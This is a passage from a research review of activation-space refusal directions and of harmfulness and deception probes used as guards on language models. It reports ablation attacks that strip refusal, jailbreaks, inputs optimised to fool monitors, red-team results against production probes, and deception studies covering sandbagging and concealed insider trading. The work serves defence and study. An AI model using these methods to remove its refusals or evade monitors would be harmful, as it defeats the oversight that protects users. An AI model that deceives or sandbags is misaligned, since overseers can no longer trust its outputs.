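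That partly fits the earlier inference from Llama-2, where a system prompt seemed to trigger refusal without using the refusal direction. But in these newer models, ablation still worked when the models were instructed to refuse harmful requests.

The failure at five dimensions may also come from how Wang, Miehling and colleagues built the spaces. For safety refusals, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of replies that refused and replies that complied. Activations at that point may reflect the wording of a refusal more than its cause. If so, the right direction could be missing from all their spaces.

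In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) trains a flexible classifier to separate activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then picks the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. This takes seconds on a laptop graphics card, whereas the cone search takes hours. The table gives attack success rates in percent after removing one, three or five directions.

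| Model | Difference-in-means, one direction | Winninger, one | Winninger, three | Winninger, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Winninger concludes that one direction is too few for larger models, but size can't be the whole explanation. Removing one direction gives 77% in Qwen2.5 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B, which is nearly the same size. Arditi and colleagues also reached 78% with one direction in the 72-billion-parameter model of an older Qwen generation. Qwen3 models reason before they answer, so their training may matter as much as their size.

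The results also depend heavily on the method. With five directions in the same model, Qwen3 8B, the cone search reached 34%, a method based on clustering prompts by topic reached 37%, and Winninger's method reached 73%. In Qwen3 14B, even Winninger's five directions left most refusals in place. Suppressing most refusals there may take more than five directions, or the method may have found the wrong ones.

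Tests on Qwen3 8B also cast doubt on whether all five are refusal directions. Adding the main direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the next one worked on some sentences but soon produced nonsense, and adding the other three had little or no effect. Winninger leaves open whether the cause is an implementation error or a misunderstanding of the geometry. Either way, Wollschläger and colleagues require a refusal direction to work when added as well as when removed, so Winninger's five directions are not comparable with a five-dimensional cone.

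Even when refusal has several directions, using only one can work best in practice. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) studies how steering vectors for unrelated behaviours can weaken refusal, and removes the refusal component from those vectors to reduce this effect. Removing one dimension preserved the intended behaviour best. Removing four or eight weakened that behaviour more, without a meaningful gain in safety.

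### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests that are not dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some categories concern safety or content policy, while others cover requests that are beyond the model's abilities, too vague or incomplete to answer, or harmless but refused by mistake.

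In Gemma, the refusal directions for two different categories typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. The safety categories clustered together, separately from the categories about ability and vagueness.

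Steering along the different directions nevertheless had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the trade-off between the two was nearly the same for every direction. At the main strength reported for Gemma, all 11 directions produced refusal rates of 92% to 100% on harmful prompts and 93% to 100% on harmless ones. Those figures alone would be weak evidence of similarity, since there is little room for differences when the model refuses almost everything. The pattern also held at lower strengths, which is better evidence, although some non-safety directions took effect more gradually.

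The steering direction changed how the models refused. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, Gemma refused a question about stealing from an old lady on the grounds that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. When it was steered along the safety directions, its refusals mostly described requests as harmful or illegal. In Llama-3 8B, the style of refusal was less closely tied to the direction.

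Removing directions separated the categories more clearly. Ablating the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly.

The paper's own figures are in tension with its claim that removing the safety direction removes safety refusals. On a common pool of harmful prompts that the unaltered models refused, removing that direction turned only 12.5% into non-refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Removing the mixed direction turned 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. The low figures for the safety direction also contrast with the near-total effect that Arditi and colleagues measured in Llama-3 8B. The broad effect of the mixed direction appears in all three models and is better supported.

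*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses sparse autoencoders to explain how different directions can have such similar effects. These networks rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. A small set of entries was active across the refusal categories, and a larger set was specific to particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers. Directions rebuilt from each category's top-ranked entries had cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

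A shared core can hide the other dimensions that a set of directions spans. Suppose, as an idealised case, that there are 11 directions of length one and every pair has a cosine of 0.5. This happens if half of each direction's squared length lies along a shared core and the other half lies along a direction of its own. The best single direction then accounts for 6/11, or 55%, of the total squared length, and the other 45% is spread evenly over ten more dimensions. A steering experiment would mostly detect the core and might find only one dimension, even though the directions span 11.

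Refusals of harmless requests seem to be spread across especially many directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Accounting for 80% of the variance took substantially more components for refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. But the variance also includes differences in topic and wording, so the number of components is not the number of directions that cause refusal.

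### What safety training contributes to the count

Another way to count refusal directions is to measure how safety training changes a model's activations. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to the activations after it. They then used singular value decomposition to split the shift into directions at right angles to each other and rank them by size.

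One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it eliminated the refusals the model had learned from the training. Several smaller directions responded to the style of a jailbreak more than to its subject. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT. A third responded when a prompt combined an imaginary scene with an instruction to begin "Sure, I'm happy to help". Removing this third direction made the model stop refusing jailbreaks that use this pattern, but it still refused other kinds.

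Pan and colleagues counted how many directions were needed in each layer to account for a chosen share of the shift. With ordinary fine-tuning, the count was one in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the end. With preference optimisation, it was still rising at the final layer. They expect higher counts with more varied training data and larger models.

This method finds only what safety training changed. Pan and colleagues note that a model may already recognise toxic content before that training, so the count could leave out the directions that represent harm, which are important for a guardrail.

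Labunets (2026) suggests in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that the low count of refusal directions may come partly from stock phrases. Many refusals in the training data begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each example pushes the model's activations towards whatever makes its first token more likely, so examples with the same first token tend to push in similar directions.

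The paper measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For the first tokens of the refusals, it equals one divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if the refusals are split evenly among four first tokens. Under some assumptions about the network, a higher stable rank for the first tokens also means a higher stable rank for the changes that training makes in the activations.

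In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, more varied refusal openings were associated with a higher stable rank and with refusals that were harder to remove by ablating one direction. This is evidence from only one small model, and the training updates only partly matched the refusal directions. But if the result holds more widely, a developer could change the number of refusal directions by rewriting the openings of refusals, without changing the model's knowledge about harm. Training that makes refusal harder to remove would also spread it across more directions.

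Directions can have a low stable rank and still span many dimensions. In the idealised case above, the 11 directions span 11 dimensions, but their stable rank is 11/6, or about 1.8, because one direction is much stronger than the rest.

### Why overlapping subspaces can still allow accurate probes

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models and found no linear subspace specific to safety in either the weights or the activations. This finding seems to rule out a compact description.

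For their experiments on weights, they took the strongest directions of the changes that alignment training makes to a base model. They then fine-tuned the aligned models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful replies. Keeping only the part of the new update that lay along these directions preserved more of the mathematical improvement, and more of the harmful behaviour, than keeping random directions. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, removing the part of the update along these directions reduced both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness. These directions seem to strongly influence behaviour in general.

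To compare activations, Ponkshe and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful content. For each set, they found the smallest subspace that held a chosen share of the activations' total squared length. They scored the overlap between pairs of subspaces from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). In some models, a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful set. They conclude that safety is "not linearly separable".

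A probe can still be accurate under these conditions. Suppose that each activation consists of three numbers. In both harmful and harmless prompts, the first two vary evenly between −10 and 10, depending on topic and wording. The third is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The first two dimensions hold about 98.5% of the squared length in both sets, so at a threshold just below that share, the two subspaces are identical and the overlap is 1. A probe that reads the third number still separates the sets perfectly, because it can use a small but consistent difference in a dimension that the overlap score leaves out.

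Linear tests for harm are therefore still possible, but the finding makes it implausible to specify harm as a subspace that harmful activations occupy and harmless ones don't. A guard has to use an activation's position within dimensions that both kinds of prompt share. In the example, a tight region around the harmful prompts would need limits on all three numbers, although a probe uses only one.

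### What the counts mean for a proof

Five dimensions are still few, but that is already around the practical limit for the grid methods described earlier, so eleven would need a different method.

The larger difficulty is that these searches give only a lower bound on the number of refusal directions in a model. A search that finds five may have missed a sixth, and Wollschläger and colleagues say they cannot rule out undiscovered regions that control refusal. A proof that ignores the other 4,091 dimensions of a typical 4,096-dimensional activation requires a guarantee that no more than five directions matter for any input.

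The experiments in which one direction was enough set an upper limit only on how many dimensions are needed to switch off most refusals on the prompts tested. The remaining dimensions may still contain information about harm, as the moral-content probe in OLMo-3 suggests.

A plateau, where adding directions stops helping, comes closer to the kind of limit a proof needs. Wang, Miehling and colleagues found almost no gain beyond one dimension for safety refusals, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit of larger cones levelled off at four dimensions. But a plateau may reflect a weakness in the search rather than a limit in the model. In Qwen3 8B, going from one direction to five raised the cone search's success rate only from 23% to 34%, while Winninger's five directions reached 73%.

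The number of request categories limits how many independent directions a comparison of their average activations can find. With 11 categories of refused request and one set of harmless prompts, the differences between the 12 averages span at most 11 dimensions. Removing those dimensions makes all the averages equal, so a difference-in-means probe finds no difference between them. But this limit applies only to the averages of those 11 categories, so nonlinear tests might still tell the prompts apart, and a twelfth category could add another dimension.

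## Probing for harmfulness apart from refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction computed from ordinary prompts could track either harm or refusal. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about a type of trade. They used Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

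### Harm at one token, refusal a few tokens later

Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's text to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Zhao and colleagues compared the activation at the last token of the instruction with the activation at the last template token. Both tokens come late enough that their activations can contain information about the whole request. But removing the template tokens reduced Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

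For each layer and each of these two tokens, Zhao and colleagues computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then measured which average was closer to the activations for the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. A harmful request that the model answered should be closer to the harmful average if activations group by harm, and closer to the harmless average if they group by refusal.

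The exceptions mostly grouped by harm at the last instruction token in all three models. They grouped by refusal at the last template token, although in Llama-2 this pattern appeared only in later layers. These results are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can be closer to the wrong group.

The difference-in-means method gives a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama-2, the average cosine between the two is about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine with the refusal direction is 0.57 for activations on refused requests and −0.14 for activations on answered requests.

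A low cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weak evidence that the model represents two separate concepts, because the directions come from different tokens. A model could represent a single concept along one direction at one token and along another direction a few tokens later. Steering experiments are a better test of whether the concepts are separate.

### The reply-inversion task

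Ordinary steering can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2. A refusal after harmfulness steering could mean that the model represents the request as dangerous, or only that the direction partly encodes refusal.

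Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which judging a request more harmful and being more inclined to refuse it lead to opposite answers. After the request they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also closer to a refusal. Adding a direction to the model's activations should change that answer to "Certainly" if the direction makes the model represent the request as more harmful, but should leave it at "No" if the direction only makes refusing words more likely.

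Adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left "No" unchanged. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. So the harmfulness direction causally affects the model's judgement of a request.

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect otherwise. They also had to reword the question for some models because those models sometimes answered the original request instead. These differences make it hard to compare the sizes of the effects, but they don't easily explain why the effects have opposite signs.

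### What happens to the harmfulness score when refusal fails

Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness score to use this result in a guard. At each layer, they take the activation at the last instruction token, compute its cosine with the harmful average and subtract its cosine with the harmless average. The score is the mean of these differences over all layers, and a positive score means harmful. At a single layer, the score amounts to a linear probe with its threshold at zero, so the full score uses one direction per layer.

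The harmfulness score was tested on three kinds of jailbreak: optimised suffixes, role-play templates, and persuasive rewordings. The suffixes and templates generally lowered the corresponding refusal score, but the harmfulness score often stayed high. A separate guard is most useful in these cases, because the model still represents the request as harmful while answering it.

Some persuasive rewordings had a negative harmfulness score, which means that the model represented a harmful request as harmless.

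Fine-tuning had much less effect on the score. Zhao and colleagues trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores on those requests barely changed. This is encouraging for an operator who attaches a guard to a model that someone else has fine-tuned. It does not show robustness to fine-tuning in general, since nothing in this training rewarded the models for lowering the score.

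### Latent Guard against Llama Guard 3

Latent Guard, the guard built on this score, needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages. It adds almost no computation because the model produces the activations anyway. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify harmful content. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each guard classified correctly. All the jailbreaks had succeeded against the model being guarded.

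| Model | Guard | Suffix jailbreaks | Persuasion jailbreaks | Template jailbreaks | Harmless but refused | Harmful but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
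| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard beats Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons, ties in one and loses in three. Its largest gains are on persuasion jailbreaks. On Qwen2, for example, it catches 75.0% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Its worst loss is on template jailbreaks, also on Qwen2, where it catches 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 catches 91.4%.

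Results were worse on text from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the Qwen2 version flagged 34.0% of the unsafe texts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 47.2%. The Llama-2 version flagged 72.7%, but it also flagged almost two-thirds of the safe ones.

On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version recognised only 39.5% of the hateful texts, against 74.7% for Llama Guard 3. After Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful examples from the dataset's sexual content category, the figure for hate rose to 91.9%. One possible explanation for this odd transfer between categories is that the guard mainly needed to adjust to the style of the texts, few of which are clear instructions. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy only on the harmful texts in this dataset, so their results don't show whether the improved guard also flags harmless texts in the same style.

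### One harmfulness direction or many

Zhao and colleagues also computed separate directions for different categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. If every pair of harmfulness directions had a cosine of 0.6, one shared direction would account for a little over 60% of their total squared length, similar to the idealised case of 11 refusal directions.

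Steering also depended on the category. In the reply-inversion task, subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence changed the model's answer to "No" on every harmful request in that category. The direction for adult content worked equally well. The direction for political campaigning changed only 32% of the answers, and the direction averaged over all categories changed 52%. A single harmfulness direction is therefore a poor substitute for the separate ones when the aim is to change the model's judgement.

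In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) used the same collection of harmful questions but reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They divided harm into 55 subconcepts, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, and trained a linear probe for each on the attention-head outputs of Llama-3.1 8B. Using singular value decomposition, they found that a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probes' weight vectors in every layer but the second to last.

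For that to happen with vectors of equal length, the typical cosine between two probes must be about 0.95. The probes for weapons and employment scams, for example, would then be almost identical. Other results in the paper suggest that the probes were this similar. When Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors, the clusters matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance. They also listed the ten highest-scoring words for some of the probes. Nine of the ten words for the weapons probe at layer 16 also appear in the list for data theft at layer 19, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

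Each probe trained on only 10 harmful questions, with 10 everyday instructions as the harmless baseline. It probably learned a general contrast between alarming questions and everyday instructions, which would be much the same for all 55 subconcepts. The probes' average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets.

The strongest evidence against a single dimension comes from a further experiment by Shah and colleagues. When they removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. One direction was enough to read harmfulness on these questions, but removing it erased very little of that information. One direction also dominated the second set of probes, accounting for at least 84% of their squared length in every layer. At least two dimensions therefore carry information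 about harm, and they did not look for a third.

The two papers are compatible, because a probe can ignore differences irrelevant to its classification, as in the earlier example of weapons and fraud. The rank of a set of probes is weak evidence of how many dimensions a region around all harmful activations would need. Differences between category averages are more relevant, and they are larger.

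Steering Llama-3.1 along the dominant direction raised the share of safe replies on JailbreakBench from 89% to nearly 100% at the highest strengths, with a small loss of accuracy on MMLU. It also reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. But in Qwen2, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. Removing all 55 directions from Llama-3.1 raised the share of safe replies only to 91%.

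The steering's effect on the model's judgement is also unclear. Singular value decomposition does not determine a direction's sign, so the steered model may reply more safely because it represents requests as more harmful and refuses them, or because it has less harmful content to draw on.

### Anthropic's probe for weapons requests

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built harmfulness probes for their commercial models. Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check prompts and replies against written rules. It refused an additional 0.38% of conversations in a sample of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chat model.

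In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved most of the checking to a linear probe on the chat model's activations. "Harmful" here means only help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the main experiments, a classifier trained on the written rules supplied the labels, so the probe learns whatever in the activations predicts those labels, which may not be the model's own representation of harm.

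At each token, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations from all layers. Training averages the result over 16 tokens, so that a single outlier does not cause a whole reply to be flagged. It also gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. Each label applies to a whole exchange, so without this weighting, the harmless opening of a conversation that later turned harmful would count as an example of harm.

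Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

The all-layer probe outputs a single number, but in this example that number depends on 188,416 inputs. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the attack success rate against this probe was about 1.4%, and it was higher for every version that used fewer layers. This supports a simple linear test for one kind of harm, but it does not show that a direction in a single layer would work as well. A certificate for the all-layer probe would have to cover the activations of all layers together.

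On the same exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, and averaging their scores let through fewer attacks than using either alone.

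The production system therefore uses both the probe and the Haiku classifier. The probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. A false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, so the probe's threshold can be low. In a trial alongside live traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

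Red-teamers with access to the guarded model spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The previous generation had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none if the attempts were independent. The new system is clearly cheaper and probably more robust.

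### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, taken from the prompt and not the reply. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

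The main difficulty was prompt length. A basic linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose that each token of a harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above 0. If a request of 100 tokens sits among 900 others, the average is 0.1 and the probe flags the prompt. If the same request sits among 900,000 others, which is about the length of the long prompts in the study, the average is almost −1 and the probe misses it, although the harmful tokens still score 10.

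A probe can avoid this by taking the prompt's highest score instead of the average, but then a long harmless prompt has many chances to trigger it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It passes each activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens, and keeps the highest average. The table compares it with two linear probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. All figures are percentages.

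| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 47.56 | 0.5 | 8.20 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 14.15 | 13.55 | 75.41 |
| Selected probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 42.46 | 1.23 | 11.48 |
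| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 20.65 | 0.7 | 19.67 |

The selected probe still misses a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, which start innocently and become malicious over several messages, and more than two-fifths of the rewritten attacks, in which another model has worked the request into a story. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts, so some of these misses may come from the threshold rather than from a lack of information in the activations. A guard that used the probe at that threshold would miss the attacks in either case.

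The paper ranks the classifiers by a single score that combines their error rates, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary prompts. The selected probe scored 2.64%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04% and the averaging linear probe 6.18%. On this measure the selected probe beat only the smallest of the three Gemini models tested, although the paper says at one point that its probes perform better than language models. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

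As at Anthropic, the best results came from a combination. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

The selected probe is also harder to use in a proof than a linear one. It includes a neural network, so the activations it flags do not all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Its output depends on every token in the prompt.

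### Inputs optimised to fool a monitor

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues first showed in 2024 that attackers can optimise inputs to make a harmfulness monitor give a low score. As with ablation, a certificate for a region of activation space gives no protection if the attack moves the activation outside that region. Ruling this out would require proving which activations harmful text can produce, and none of the probing studies attempts this.

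Defences have had partial success. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read the reply as the model writes it. The probe on a Llama model caught 65% of inputs chosen to minimise its score, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. The probe on a Mistral model was specific to one type of jailbreak and caught none. In another test, the Llama probe stopped every attack but also every harmless request, so it was not distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

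*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes during fine-tuning to make the model itself less harmful. The resulting models resisted two standard attacks, but neither attack took the probe into account. The paper acknowledges that such tests cannot establish security. Kramár and colleagues also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

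Requests in cipher are an easier problem. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for harmful intent on text in five ciphers. When Llama-3.1 could not read the ciphers, the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.60. After the model was fine-tuned to read them, the probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 without being retrained. A probe on the chat model itself can therefore start to detect enciphered requests at about the time the model becomes able to answer them.

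## Probing for lies and deception

A guardrail could also check whether the model is lying. Researchers build linear probes for this much as they do for harmfulness, but the probes have targeted three different things: whether a statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, and whether the model intends to mislead.

These targets often coincide, and a probe trained only on such cases may track any of them. But one can occur without another. A model that learned a wrong date in training states a falsehood when it repeats the date, but it isn't lying. If a model's instructions say that a house has termites and it tells a buyer that there are no pests, it contradicts something it represents as true. It could also mislead the buyer with a true statement, for example that an inspector reported no termites, when the inspector never looked for any.

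*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. By this definition, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false, whether or not they are. Neither definition covers misleading truths.

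### Truth directions

Early work studied the truth of simple statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-2 models sentences such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and recorded the activation at the end of each one. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false sentences formed visibly separate groups. They had chosen which activations to study by replacing activations from the Chicago sentence with those from a true sentence about Toronto. Replacing the ones at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to label the Chicago sentence true, which shows that later layers use the information in those activations.

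Negation changed the direction that separated true sentences from false ones. At one layer of Llama-2 13B, the direction for sentences about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for the same sentences with "not" inserted. A probe trained on the plain sentences might have learned to detect closely associated names instead of truth, since such names appear together in true plain sentences but in false negated ones.

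Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The other direction, t_P, reverses under negation.

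Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1). True plain statements are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), while true negated statements are at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). A probe trained on plain statements can add the two numbers, which gives 2 for true and −2 for false. But the sum is 0 for every negated statement, so it doesn't separate true from false there. Adding negated statements to the training data forces the probe to rely on the first number, which separates true from false in both kinds of statement.

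In Llama-3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in several other models, and no significant third dimension when they added German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or". Their classifier, trained only on simple factual statements, correctly labelled about 94% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies from role-playing scenarios, including the termite case.

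In these tests, two directions were enough to tell true statements from false ones. But after Bürger and colleagues removed both, a newly trained probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, although it did not generalize to other topics. They say that the truth subspace is *at least* two-dimensional and that other kinds of statement may reveal more structure.

### A probe for strategic deception

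Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, probed for intent rather than truth. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The training data pair each simple fact with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. The experimenters supply the same model reply in both cases, without its ending. The probe therefore gets activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that would make the statement true or false, so it has to learn how activations differ under the two instructions.

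The tests used Llama 3.3 70B in quite different situations, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation) and concealing insider trading (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the AUROC as between 0.96 and 0.999, which is impressive for a linear probe trained on simple facts.

The probe's recall, the share of deceptive responses it flags, was at least 96% at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses. When Cooney and colleagues tried to replicate this figure, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens in ordinary responses, even though the probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens. When they set the threshold from these averages instead, recall fell to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must be stricter,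 so the original one probably flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

### Why rare deception produces mostly false alarms

Even if a probe's recall were close to the original figure, most of the responses it flags could be false alarms. Suppose a model writes 100,000 responses, 100 of them deceptive, and a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe would flag about 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones.

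| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the probe's 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. With the corrected recall of 73.2%, about 73 alarms would be correct and 999 would still be false. For half of the alarms to be correct at 95% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common deception is.

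A guard that blocks every flagged response would therefore block mostly honest ones. But if the probe only selects responses for a slower check, as Anthropic's weapons probe does, it reduces the number to check from 100,000 to 1,094. The false-alarm rate may still be higher on real traffic than in the test. Natarajan and colleagues report that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

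### Deceptive replies or deceptive instructions

A probe built by contrasting two instructions may only detect which instruction the model received. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides good evidence for this from four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models were told either to answer factual questions honestly or to give false answers, but they still answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive. In the 27B model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 on successful lies and 0.998 on these correct answers.

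So the probe does not detect that the model has lied. It might detect an intention to lie that the model failed to carry out, or only an effect of the instruction's wording. Jayabahu found that probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even when the experimenter inserted replies that gave no answer, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, training facts, layer and choice of token. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. The researchers take this as evidence that the probes capture intent rather than content. I think the results fit equally well with the possibility that each probe learned whatever its instruction pair changes in the activations,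 whether or not that is intent.

### Counting deception directions by null-space projection

Iterative null-space projection is a way to count the directions that carry information about a label. The experimenter trains a linear probe, removes its direction from every activation, and trains a new probe on what remains. The experimenter repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing, and takes the number of rounds as the count.

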